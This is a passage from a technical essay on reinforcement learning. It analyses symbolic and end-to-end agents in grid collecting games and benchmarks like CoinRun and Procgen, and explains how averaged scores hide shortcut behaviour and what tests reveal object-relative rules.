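Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in a fruit-collecting game in a maze of 76 cells. At the start of each game, every cell except the starting cell had a 50% chance of holding a fruit worth 1. Two ghosts moved at random, and touching one carried a penalty of 10. The system had a separate learner for each cell that could hold a fruit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the central area and stayed there until a ghost came close. With 0.4, it went for the nearest fruits and played almost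 optimally. A low discount factor makes distant fruits matter less, which prevents most attractors, but it also makes distant fruits hard to detect. Six moves from a fruit, the best move is worth only 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, and the method became unstable when the researchers added a little random noise to the rewards.

Learning values separately is still useful because the summed values, though wrong in some situations, are much easier to learn. In another test, Laroche and colleagues trained networks to predict the value of boards with five pieces of fruit on a five-by-five grid, using only 1,000 example boards. Perfect knowledge of the true optimal values gives better play than perfect knowledge of the summed values, but after so few examples, the networks that learned the summed values played better. Training was faster still when a network predicted a separate value for each cell.

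### Dividing by distance

SRL+CS keeps the discount factor at 0.9 and changes how the agent combines its tables. It divides each object's Q-values by the square of the straight-line distance to that object before adding them:

chosen action = the action a with the highest sum over objects k of Q(sₖ, a) / dₖ²

In the example with three crosses, the squared distances are 4, 10 and 10. The weighted sum for right is 0.9/4 + 2 × 0.5905/10 = 0.343. For left it is 0.729/4 + 2 × 0.729/10 = 0.328, so the agent now makes the better choice and goes right. The rule also breaks the loop on the board with four crosses. Once the agent has moved up, the cross next to it has full weight, while the weights of the other three are divided by 5, 5 and 9. Collecting the cross has a value of 1.34, against 1.22 for stepping back.

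However, dividing by distance is a rule of thumb, and it can turn a good choice into a bad one. On the wide board from the section on theory, with one cross two cells to the left and three crosses three, four and five cells to the right, the better plan is to go right first. Going right scores higher under the plain sum, by 2.92 to 2.68, but going left scores higher under the weighted sum, by 0.356 to 0.344. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not guaranteed to always work. It does well in the collecting game because going to the nearest cross is usually a good plan there.

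### The six experiments

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues compared SRL+CS with SRL, ordinary tabular Q-learning and a deep Q-network in ten runs of 1,000 games each. In most of the experiments, the agent started in the centre of the board, and a game ended when it had collected all the crosses or made 100 moves. In their version of the game, crosses appear as plus signs and circles as minus signs.

Experiment 1 used three boards of increasing size, each with a single cross in a random place and no circles. As the board grew, Q-learning needed many more moves than SRL+CS to learn to collect the cross. SRL did about as well as SRL+CS, as expected, because with one object no other object can receive credit by mistake and there is nothing to add up across objects. The experiment isolates the benefit of the offsets, which both symbolic agents have.

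In Experiment 2, the agents trained on a fixed layout with eight crosses and eight circles. SRL+CS learned fastest, and more than 90% of the objects it collected were crosses. It couldn't average 100% because it still made a tenth of its moves at random. The deep Q-network did badly, although Garnelo and colleagues had found that one could collect only crosses on this kind of layout. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues think this is probably because they did not tune its settings extensively. Their deep Q-network's results are therefore weak evidence of what such networks can do, even on a fixed layout.

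In Experiment 3, the objects started in new random places every game, and only SRL+CS learned an effective policy. In Experiment 4, the agents trained on the fixed layout and then played on random ones, without further learning or random exploration. Crosses made up nearly all the objects that SRL+CS collected, and 15% of those that SRL collected. The plot also shows 70% for Deep Symbolic RL and 50% for the deep Q-network, which d'Avila Garcez and colleagues took from the 2016 paper. They had only percentages for these two agents on this test, not scores, so the comparison doesn't establish how many crosses each agent collected.

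SRL's 15% is also strange, because SRL is a simplified copy of an agent that reached 70%, and even an agent that wanders at random reaches 50%. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues explain that SRL collected nothing in many runs, which lowered its average share. Attractors are a plausible cause, since SRL adds up Q-values with a discount factor of 0.9 and made no random moves in testing that could have freed it. As they describe it, SRL also lacks the original system's limit on distance, so faraway crosses affect every decision. Misplaced credit could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, SRL is a much weaker agent than Deep Symbolic RL, so the gap between SRL and SRL+CS is larger than the progress made since 2016.

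D'Avila Garcez and colleagues also ran the experiments with each of their two changes alone. They write that each change helped but only the combination performed well in all the tasks. They give no figures, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better credit and how much from the distance rule.

The last two experiments used very small boards, games of at most ten moves and a penalty of 10 for a circle. The agents trained on one layout with a single cross and a single circle. The best of the ten runs for each method then played on two other layouts without further learning. In Experiment 5, both symbolic agents collected the cross and avoided the circle, while Q-learning moved at random and the deep Q-network collected nothing. In Experiment 6, both symbolic agents took the circle first and then the cross in every game, for a total of −9. Q-learning moved at random and did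 better.

The failure comes from how the tables store what the agent has learned. In training, the agent never moved up while directly below a circle, so the entry for "up" with a circle directly above kept its starting value. For example, the circle might be directly to the agent's right in training, with the cross diagonally up and to the right. If the agent steps right, it loses 10 points, and the circle table records −10 for moving right when a circle is directly to the right. The agent learns to go up and then right instead, and the cross table gives "up" a value of 0.9. SRL+CS does not update the cross table when the agent hits the circle, so "right" keeps a value of 0 there unless the agent tries that move again after the circle has gone.

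If the circle is moved directly above the agent and the cross stays where it was, "up" gets 0.9/2 = 0.45 from the cross and nothing from the circle, while "right" gets 0 from both, so the agent moves up onto the circle. A bigger penalty would not have helped, because the entry that should contain it is still 0, and dividing 0 by a small distance gives 0. A single upward collision in training would have been enough, because with a learning rate of 1 the agent would have recorded the penalty immediately.

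D'Avila Garcez and colleagues blame Q-learning because it assigns values to pairs of state and action, so the agent can't learn a general rule that touching a circle is bad from any direction. Offset tables do not share experience between directions. A table that treated quarter turns of a scene as equivalent would have avoided this particular mistake.

Experiment 6 also casts doubt on the success in Experiment 5. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues suggest that the symbolic agents had learned to move up and to the right, the correct route in both the training and test layouts of Experiment 5. The agents may have missed the circle there because it was not on their path. If so, the experiment shows that approaching a cross transfers to a new layout, but not that avoiding a circle does.

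### What the agent learned and what its designers supplied

D'Avila Garcez and colleagues concluded from Experiment 3 that SRL+CS "must have learned sub-tasks" that did not depend on where the objects were. But SRL has the same offset tables, so its choices are just as independent of absolute position, and it failed on the same boards. Success therefore depended on correct credit and on how the agent combined its tables, rather than on object-relative behaviour.

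The SRL+CS agent learned from rewards that crosses are good and circles bad, and that "up" brings it closer to an object above. Before Experiment 4, it had practised at many different offsets by approaching the eight crosses of the fixed layout from various sides.

The designers gave the agent the types and positions of the objects, told it which object was the agent, and built in the offset tables, the contact rule and the distance rule. The contact rule identifies which object a reward came from. The distance rule determines which sub-task comes first when several compete. Its formula is fixed, so the agent learns nothing about priorities beyond the Q-values that the formula uses.

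A designer could fill in the tables by hand, entering 0.9ᵏ for each move relative to a cross, −1 for each move that touches a circle, and 0 for the others. On an open board, this agent would play just like a fully trained SRL+CS agent, without any training. The high share of crosses on random boards is good evidence that the trained agent had learned most of the entries it needed. Its ability to use them anywhere on the board, and to combine them, came from the design. SRL+CS satisfies claim (a) on the boards tested, but (b) and both parts of (c) were largely built in.

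### Logic-based successors

Later systems left more of this work to a neural network. Badreddine and Spranger gave a deep Q-network the usual image of the board and extra maps, each a five-by-five grid marking the cells that contain one type of object. Pretrained object detectors produced these maps. Further maps marked cells to "go to" and cells to "avoid". These came from statements the designers wrote for each version of the game, such as "every circle is something to go to", which a system called Logic Tensor Networks turned into numbers. Unlike the tables in SRL+CS, these maps give absolute positions, so the network had to learn how to move toward a marked cell.

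In two experiments, the game changed every 50 epochs of 200,000 moves each. In one, only the colours of the objects and background changed. The network without extra maps had to relearn the task after each change. With maps of object types, it learned faster, and its score fell less with each successive change. Adding the "go to" and "avoid" maps made almost no difference, since the roles of the objects stayed the same.

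In the other experiment, the colours stayed the same but the roles changed, so the agent might have to collect circles in one version and avoid them in the next. Information about the types no longer helped, and the network relearned the task each time just as it did from images alone. With the "go to" and "avoid" maps, it again learned faster and lost less at each change.

This is better evidence of learned reuse than the SRL+CS experiments. The designers told the network what to collect, but it learned to go to marked cells and keep off others, and it carried this behaviour over from circles to crosses and squares. There were only four versions in eight blocks of training, so some must have been repeated. Repetition alone can't explain the improvement, however, because the network without the maps saw the same versions and still had to relearn them. The experiment doesn't show whether the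 network responded to a marked cell in the same way from everywhere on the board. Since objects started in random places throughout training, it could have learned different parts of the board separately.

*SymDQN* (Amador and Gierasimczuk, 2025) added Logic Tensor Network modules to a similar deep Q-network, also on a five-by-five grid with shapes that carry different rewards. The modules help the agent recognise shapes and predict their rewards, and they guide its actions. In an ablation study, which compares versions of a system with parts removed, the full architecture significantly improved both the agent's performance and its precision. This supports claim (a), that symbolic knowledge helps an agent score well. It is less relevant to whether the agent approaches an object the same way everywhere, because better recognition and reward prediction could raise the score without changing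 how the agent approaches objects.

In all of these systems, designers define at least some of the concepts. In larger games, even a relation as simple as "left of" is hard to define in advance. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Atari games in which agents follow logical rules such as "go right if you are left of a ladder". In Kangaroo, the rule is useful only if the player and the ladder are on the same platform. In Seaquest, a player can be left of a diver at any height. In Skiing, the relevant position is the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags. Earlier logic-based agents needed a person to write a separate definition for each game.

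GRAIL instead learns the relation while it learns to play. A large language model supplies a generic definition of "left", which training then adjusts by rewarding good play and penalising large departures from the generic version. The learned relation covered horizontal bands along the platforms in Kangaroo and diagonal regions above the flags in Skiing. In simplified versions of the games, GRAIL's agents matched or outperformed agents with handwritten definitions. In the full games, there was a trade-off between earning reward and completing the intended goal.

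Shindo and colleagues include the penalty because training relations for reward alone often gives them poor or uninterpretable meanings. For example, an agent can score well even if the relation it learns for "left of" no longer matches that meaning. Even with objects and logical rules built in, reward does not fully determine which relation the agent learns.

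## What average scores hide, and what to measure instead

An agent's total reward doesn't show how the agent earned it. Garnelo and colleagues compare two agents that both score 1 in the collecting game. One collected ten crosses and nine circles, roughly what it would get by ignoring shape, while the other collected one cross and nothing else. The share of crosses among the objects collected distinguishes them, at 53% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

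The share also misleads because it does not measure how much an agent collects. An agent that takes one cross and then wanders over empty cells gets the same 100% as one that collects every cross on the board. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share together with the score, because the share alone makes a very conservative agent look better than it is. A perfect share does not prove that the agent can tell the shapes apart either, since the deep Q-network got 100% too by following its diagonal route.

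If an agent collects nothing in a run, its share of crosses is undefined. Counting such runs as 0% gave SRL its average of 15% in Experiment 4, but very different agents could have the same average. An agent that ignores shape would average 15% if it collected nothing in seven runs and equal numbers of crosses and circles in three. So would an agent that distinguishes the shapes fairly well, if it collected nothing in eight runs and three quarters of the objects it collected in each of the other two were crosses.

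Averaging the share of crosses across games can be misleading even when the agent collects something in every game. If it collects one cross in one game, and five crosses and ten circles in the next, the shares are 100% and 33%. Their average is 67%, although only 6 of the 16 objects collected were crosses. The average numbers of crosses and circles, together with how often the agent collected nothing, are more informative.

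### Averaging over layouts

Those counts are still averages over boards. Suppose a researcher tests two agents on 100 boards, each with one object to collect. The object is directly above the agent on 80 boards and directly below on the other 20. One agent always goes up. The other goes toward the object wherever it is, but misses it one time in five.

| Agent | Object above (80 boards) | Object below (20 boards) | All boards |
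|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes up | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Approaches the object, with slips | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a and b are an agent's success rates when the object is above and below it, its overall score is 0.8a + 0.2b. An overall score of 80% is compatible with any value of b from 0 to 100%, with a falling from 100% to 75% as b rises. Testing on a thousand boards in the same proportions would measure the overall score more precisely but leave b just as uncertain. Testing on five boards with the object below the agent would be more useful, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of such boards would fail all five only about once in 3,000 tests.

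The mix of boards also determines which agent looks better. The agent that always goes up scores 50% when the object is above on half the boards. If the object is above on 90 boards out of 100, that agent scores 90% and beats the agent that responds to the object, which scores 80%.

The second agent's 80% could itself be an average of unequal scores. The agent may fail at random, or it may always fail in one of the board's five columns, and the table would look the same. Splitting the results reveals only differences related to the feature the researcher splits by, so it helps to have some idea of what the agent might be relying on.

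### Averaging over runs, checkpoints and tasks

Researchers usually train the same method several times, because random differences in starting weights and exploration can lead to different behaviour. Averaging over these runs can hide differences in success between layouts, even when the results are split by layout. If five agents always go up and five always go down, their average success is 50% for objects above and 50% for objects below, which ten agents with no preference might also achieve by guessing. To see the difference, researchers have to split each run's results by layout.

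In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues studied how much published comparisons depend on which runs are used. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see what a study with fewer runs would have reported. Papers commonly use 3 to 10 runs, but the median score across games was still quite uncertain with 50 runs. They also reanalysed published Procgen results and found that a number of claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of showing up on a randomly chosen game.

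A few games can dominate an agent's mean score across games. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an average human, some agents score above 50 on the game James Bond. The median stays the same even if an agent scores zero on nearly half the games. Agarwal's team recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean, and it needs far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

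The interquartile mean does not show differences between layouts, because each score in it is already an average over episodes (100 in the study of 26 games). Ten agents that always go up would each score 80%, so their interquartile mean would also be 80%. Trimming the results of individual boards instead would hide even more. Either agent in the table has 80 successes and about 20 failures, so discarding the lowest 25 results would remove every failure and give both agents 100%.

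Trimming can also remove runs that matter here. Suppose two of eight runs end with agents that collect nothing, while the other six score 6 each. The mean is 4.5 and the interquartile mean is 6. Ignoring a few odd runs may be fine when choosing between algorithms, but a failure in a quarter of the runs matters when asking whether training produces a reusable rule. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the fraction of runs that exceed each possible score, which would show the two failures.

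A checkpoint is a copy of the agent from some point in training. Some researchers report the score of the final checkpoint, and others report the highest score at any checkpoint, which tends to be higher partly because picking the highest score favours lucky ones. According to Agarwal and colleagues, this choice can matter more than the difference between two algorithms. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat another called DER, but when they scored DER in the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher than CURL's published results.

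Current practice often combines several of these averages. For example, *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes each run's mean reward over the last 10% of training, then the interquartile mean of those values across runs. The result is stable, but it mixes successive versions of each agent. An agent that alternates between always going up and always going down would appear to be consistently mediocre.

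In their last two experiments, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues instead selected the best run, but the training score on a fixed layout is a poor guide to which run will transfer. Robot benchmarks have a similar problem when an arm can earn a high mean reward by replaying motions from training.

### Results for individual test cases

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, recommend that researchers break down scores by relevant features and publish the result of every test case. One system they cite classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong for 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. They also cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

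A full record of each test of a reinforcement learner would include the starting board, every move and the final score. Other researchers could then split the results by features that the original team had not considered. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such records should be standard, and presents an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items from widely used benchmarks.

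Detailed breakdowns require someone to label the features of each case, and small groups of cases can differ by chance. If a researcher splits the results by 20 features that make no difference and applies the usual 5% threshold to each, about one will look important anyway. The 2023 article therefore advises choosing the features in advance where possible, correcting for the number of comparisons, and testing on many varied cases.

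Burnell, Burden and colleagues, in *Not a Number* (2022), tried this approach on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents search for rewards in a simulated three-dimensional arena. They examined 68 agents, mostly deep reinforcement learners, on 99 of the simplest tasks, where the agent only has to reach a reward in the open. They listed features that should affect success, such as the reward's size and distance and whether it starts behind the agent, as well as two that should not: its colour and whether it is on the left or right.

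The agent Sparklemotion succeeded much more often with rewards on one side than on the other, rather like the agent that always goes up. Juohmaru, another agent, had a similar success rate on these tasks but did well mainly when the reward was large and close, so its failures were easier to predict.

*Not a Number* also tested how well the features predict held-out results. Predictions from each agent's average success were wrong 33.6% of the time. Using the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and front-or-back position reduced this to 20.6%, and adding the other features, including the reward's side, reduced it only to 19.7%. Side made little difference across all agents, though it mattered a great deal for Sparklemotion, so group results can hide a shortcut that one agent uses.

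A simple correction for an uneven mix of tests is to calculate the success rate for each combination of features and average those rates equally. In the example with 100 boards, the agent that always goes up would score 50% and the other would score 80%. In the competition, the corrected measure correlated at 0.96 with plain success, so it would have changed the assessment of only a few agents.

### Inferring abilities from features

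Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, went further and estimated each agent's underlying abilities. Their model treats success as requiring both navigation and sight. In outline, before an allowance for random noise:

P(success) = σ(navigation ability − difficulty of the reward's position + side effect) × σ(visual ability − difficulty of seeing the reward)

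The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difficulty of the position increases with distance and is higher when the reward is behind the agent. The side effect is positive when the reward is on the agent's preferred side. Because the model multiplies the two probabilities, excellent sight cannot make up for an inability to move around. A statistical program then estimates the abilities and side preference that best explain an agent's successes and failures. It needs only that agent's results, whereas many psychological methods require data from a whole population.

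On 69 Animal-AI tasks, the model showed strong side preferences in some agents. It also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agents' average scores did, for agents that succeeded on between 20% and 70% of tasks. These 69 tasks differ from the 99 in the earlier analysis, and on them Juohmaru's success rate was 54% and Sparklemotion's was 36%. Whether two agents count as equally good can therefore depend on which tasks are used.

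Nobody knows the true abilities of the competition's agents, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test with simulated ones. One team invented 30 agents and generated their results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A second team tried to infer each agent's abilities from these results alone, and described about 75% of the agents correctly. The second team did well with agents that understood object permanence but had another weakness, such as poor navigation, but failed to identify the "fraudsters", which used tricks such as going to where they had last seen the reward.

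These fraudsters pose a problem similar to the one in the collecting game. If a shortcut and a rule succeed and fail on the same tests, better statistics will not help distinguish them, and the researcher needs tests on which the two lead to different behaviour.

Analysing an agent's choices can also help. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ForageWorld, a large grid world with food, water and predators. Agents that could see all around them and agents that could see only ahead had similar final scores but explored very differently. A regression on where the agents chose to return for food showed that they preferred places where they had seen more food and met fewer predators.

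A researcher could analyse the collecting game in the same way, by predicting each move first from the objects' positions relative to the agent, and then from those positions plus the agent's absolute position on the board. If adding absolute position clearly improves the predictions on an open board, away from the edges, the agent's choices depend not only on where the objects are relative to it but also on where it is on the board.

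### A battery of tests

Changing one thing at a time and watching the agent's next move gives more direct evidence. The table shows how four kinds of agent would respond to five such tests on an open board.

| Test | Follows a fixed route | Approaches the nearest object | Approaches the nearest cross, ignoring circles | Approaches the nearest cross, avoiding circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a lone cross at each offset | Often moves away from it | Approaches it | Approaches it | Approaches it |
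| Move the agent and cross together | Move depends on the cell | Same move | Same move | Same move |
| Exchange the nearest cross with a circle further away | No change | Approaches the circle | Approaches a cross | Approaches a cross |
| Remove the nearest cross | No change | Turns to the next object | Turns to the next cross | Turns to the next cross |
| Put a circle between the agent and the cross | No change | Touches the circle | Touches the circle | Goes round |

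On a five-by-five board, a researcher can test all 600 placements of the agent and a single cross, and record whether the first move brings the agent closer to the cross. An agent that moves at random gets closer in about 42% of placements on average, and so does one that always goes up. Grouping the results by offset, meaning the cross's position relative to the agent, distinguishes the two, because the agent that always goes up is right for every offset with the cross in a higher row and wrong for all the others.

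**The same pair in different places.** An object-relative agent should go right in all 20 placements that have the cross one cell to its right. This tests claim (b), but the researcher must also check that the moves are correct, because the agent that always goes up is perfectly consistent. When the cross is diagonal to the agent, two moves are equally good, so it is better to compare action probabilities than single moves. The result is informative mainly for end-to-end learners.

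One test is to swap a positive object with a negative one, such as a cross with a circle, so that the same cells stay occupied. An agent that heads for crowded regions or follows a fixed route will carry on as before, while one that responds to shape should change its move whenever the swap changes the best option. Swapping the rewards of the two shapes instead measures how the agent relearns, because the agent cannot know about that change until it has touched an object.

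Removing an object shows whether it affected the agent's choice. On the earlier board, with crosses at (2, 0), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), an agent that has perfect tables and adds up Q-values goes left. Without the cross at (−3, 1), its sums are 1.49 for right and 1.46 for left, so it goes right. An agent that approaches the nearest cross goes right on both boards. This change in direction shows that the first agent was weighing several crosses together, which its score would not reveal.

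To check whether an agent can combine two sub-tasks, the researcher first tests it with a cross alone and a circle alone, and then with both together. Suppose the agent reaches 95% of the lone crosses and avoids 95% of the lone circles. If the errors are independent, it should do both about 90% of the time when a circle is in the way. A much lower figure would mean that the agent has both skills but cannot combine them. A high figure is most convincing if training never included that combination, since the agent might otherwise have learned it as a separate pattern.

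Even an agent that passes all five tests may lack the single shared part that claim (c) requires. To check for this part, a researcher would have to retrain the agent on one side of the board or examine the network.

### The objection from impossible scenes

One objection to such tests is that they can create scenes the agent could never meet. A network that has always seen boards full of objects may behave oddly when it sees a lone cross because the image is unfamiliar, even if it has a good rule for ordinary boards.

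For agents that train on random layouts, careful design avoids much of this problem. If the game places objects uniformly at random, swapping a cross and a circle produces a starting board as likely as the original. Boards with an object missing occur in normal play after the agent has collected something. A board with only a cross on it is also possible, but a good agent will rarely see one if the board starts with many circles, because it leaves most of the circles uncollected. The researcher can instead gather many ordinary boards with the nearest cross at a given offset and compare the agent's moves on those.

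When an agent has trained only on a fixed layout, nearly every changed board is new to it. Garnelo and colleagues point out that their fixed grid is one of the layouts that random placement could produce, so the random boards belong to the same game. An agent that fails on them may still have learned its training task well, but the failure shows that its behaviour depends on the training layout, which is what the test is meant to detect.

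Some useful tests will still produce unusual scenes, and these need a control. For example, a researcher who removes the cross that the agent was approaching should also, in a separate test, remove a distant circle that ought not to affect the move. An agent that changes direction only when the cross is removed is probably responding to the cross. If it behaves erratically in both tests, the unfamiliar image may be the cause, and the results provide little evidence about whether the agent has a rule.

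## Training end-to-end learners on many layouts

The deep Q-network that stayed at chance on random boards in 2016 had only 100,000 moves to learn from. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues gave end-to-end learners 256 million moves each and varied the number of training layouts. Their experiments and the ones that followed are the main evidence on whether varying the layouts is enough to produce object-relative behaviour.

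### CoinRun and the number of layouts

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. The obstacles in between, some of which move, kill the character on contact. The coin is the only reward.

A program builds each level from a number called a seed, which sets the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, so the researchers could train an agent on exactly 100 levels and test it on others from the same program. They also trained agents on a new level in every episode, for a total of about two million levels.

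All the agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of deriving them from Q-values. Some used Nature-CNN, the small three-layer network used in the original deep Q-network, and others used the deeper Impala-CNN. The table shows the percentage of levels they solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, held-out | Impala-CNN, training | Impala-CNN, held-out |
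|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, Impala-CNN and Nature-CNN both did about 33 points worse on held-out levels than on the training levels. The gap fell below two points at 4,000 levels for Impala-CNN, but not until 16,000 for Nature-CNN. Standard ways of discouraging memorisation, such as covering random patches of the image, also helped. Making the agent's moves more random during training helped more than any of these, perhaps because random moves make a memorised route unreliable.

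These results show that the agents learned to get through unfamiliar levels, but not to approach coins. An agent that keeps going right and avoids obstacles will collect every coin. In a later version of CoinRun, a policy that could not see the screen still earned about half the maximum reward, so the 67% on held-out levels is less impressive than it looks. More levels can't expose this shortcut, because the coin was on the right in all two million levels. The section on changing the scene at test time covers what happens when the coin is moved.

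The game also builds in some object-relative behaviour because it always centres the image on the agent, so an obstacle's position in the image is its offset from the agent. Even a network that flattens its feature maps can therefore apply what it has learned about an obstacle just ahead anywhere in the level.

Cobbe and colleagues removed the shortcut in a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, which scatters several coins at random across the platforms. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9. The agents used Impala-CNN with memory and trained for two billion moves.

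| Training levels | Average score, training | Average score, held-out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| New level every episode | 16.0 | 15.9 |

This is better evidence that agents can learn to find coins, since no single direction leads to them. However, an agent could collect them by searching all the platforms in a set order, like the agent that sweeps the board row by row. A small gap also does not guarantee a good policy. With 25,600 levels the gap had gone, but the score was still about a quarter lower than with unlimited levels.

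In a third game, RandomMazes, the agent sees only the nine-by-nine cells around it and has to find a goal. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of held-out ones, and the gap closed only with 128,000 training mazes. Agents therefore still need many layouts even when the view is centred on them.

### Procgen and random placement

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to the 16 Procgen games. The program usually places objects at random, with every valid position equally likely, which breaks many shortcuts based on position. Agents trained for 200 million moves on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on held-out levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

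In many of the games, agents' training scores rose once the number of levels passed a certain point. If agents memorised each level separately, more levels would be harder to learn in the same number of moves. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that easier levels prepare an agent for harder ones. The rise in scores is indirect evidence of reuse, but it does not show whether agents reuse a way of approaching objects or some other skill, such as timing jumps.

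In another experiment, agents played the levels in the same order every time, and an episode ended at the first failure. They became good at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the order became random, almost nothing they had learned worked on other levels.

FruitBot is the Procgen game most like collecting crosses and avoiding circles. A robot moves through gaps in a series of walls and gains points for fruit, but loses more for touching anything else. About half the objects are fruit, so picking up everything would be a bad strategy. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO for eight billion moves to find out how high a score was possible. They watched the resulting policy play and judged it very close to optimal. An end-to-end learner can therefore learn to collect good objects and avoid bad ones when they are placed at random, as claim (a) states.

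Claim (b) does not follow. Trumpp and colleagues' results for Bigfish, another Procgen game, show that an ordinary Impala-CNN trained on random layouts can still respond differently when all the characters shift together.

### Changing what the agent sees

Changing the image an agent sees can make the same experience more useful. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) tested three changes in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*. Translation keeps the player's character in the centre of the image. Rotation turns the image so that the character always faces up, then converts the agent's moves back to the game's original directions. Cropping shows only the area around the character and requires translation.

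Their simplest game, Simple Zelda, has no walls or enemies. The character starts in the centre and has to pick up a key and take it to a door. The key and door were always to the character's left in the 1,190 training levels and always to its right in the 1,190 test levels. Zelda adds walls and moving enemies, and in Solarfox the player collects diamonds while dodging bullets. The agents trained on only five levels for each of these two games.

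| View | Simple Zelda | Zelda | Solarfox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole board, fixed | 0.0% | 0.4% | 49.0% |
| Rotated | 70.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Centred | 3.8% | 1.0% | 86.1% |
| Centred and rotated | 49.0% | 0.9% | 55.1% |
| Centred and cropped | 14.9% | 5.2% | 90.7% |
| Centred, cropped and rotated | 62.9% | 22.0% | 86.4% |

These are the percentages of games won on held-out levels. In Simple Zelda, every version of the agent won essentially all of its training games. The training set covered every arrangement of key and door on the left, but agents with the ordinary view won none of the test games because they had learned to go left. Centring the image hardly helped, because the agents had never seen a key to their right and so had no chance to learn how to respond to one.

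Rotation helped because the character starts each game facing a random direction. A key on the board's left can then appear on any side of the image, so the agent practises approaching keys in all four directions. The same merging of quarter turns would have avoided SRL+CS's mistake in Experiment 6.

The best result with rotation was only 70.5%, although in principle it should have worked perfectly. Turning a training level by 180 degrees produces one of the test levels, so to an agent that sees only the rotated image, a key on the right while it faces up should look the same as a key on the left while it faces down. The image probably still contained some clue to the original directions.

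Ye and colleagues had already found one such clue. In early tests, agents trained with rotation still went left because they could tell from the character's pixels how far the image had been turned. Replacing the character with a plain square fixed this. Replacing all the other objects in the same way made little further difference, so the remaining clue was probably something else.

The best view depends on the game. In Solarfox, where the player must stay away from bullets and the edges, centring raised the win rate from 49% to 86%, while rotation alone made even training difficult. In Zelda, all three changes together raised the win rate from almost nothing to 22%, which is still low, though the agents had only five levels to learn from. In a fourth game, Boulderdash, the agents won at most 30% of their training games and about 1% of the test games, so its results are little help in comparing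 the views.

These agents still learned from pixels, but the program needed the character's position and the direction it faced. The agents therefore had a small symbolic prior about one object and learned the rest.

### Centred views and new combinations

In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) tested whether a centred view also helps an agent combine what it has learned. Their agent read short instructions such as "put the picture frame on the bed". It practised finding ten objects but putting only three of them on the bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there.

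In a nine-by-nine grid seen from above, agents succeeded 40% of the time. With a five-by-five view centred on the agent, they succeeded 60% of the time, although the training task was harder for them. Agents in a three-dimensional room with a first-person view did about as well, at 63%. Each condition had only five agents, and results varied a good deal within the two grid conditions.

Hill and colleagues think a centred view helps because the agent always appears in the same place in the image, which fits what theory predicts for a network that flattens its feature maps. The smaller view also hides part of the room, which might have forced the agent to learn more robustly. To check this, they tried a centred view large enough to show the whole room at all times. Success was 64%, so hiding part of the room was evidently not what helped.

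The number of training objects also mattered. Agents trained to put about 20 objects on a bed or tray in the three-dimensional room succeeded over 90% of the time with ten other objects. This supports the second half of claim (c), since the agents applied a skill to objects they had never used it on. It is weaker evidence about layouts, because the new element in the test was the combination of object and instruction.

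They also built a collecting game very similar to the one with crosses and circles. The agent starts at a random place in a grid with eight randomly placed objects, four of each of two kinds. In each episode, one kind is correct and earns a point per object, while touching the other kind ends the episode. In one version an instruction names the correct kind, and in the other the agent has to try an object and remember whether it earned a point.

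In testing, the agents faced combinations of colour and shape that they had never met in training. Results for the version without instructions include only episodes in which the first object was correct. Both versions of the agent scored well above chance. A standard network can therefore learn to collect randomly placed objects, and can learn during the episode which kind to collect, without a list of objects. The test did not check whether the network approaches an object in the same way from every cell.

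### Attention between objects

In the experiments above, a better view helped the network relate objects to the agent. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) instead changed the network, adding a module that compares every part of the image with every other part.

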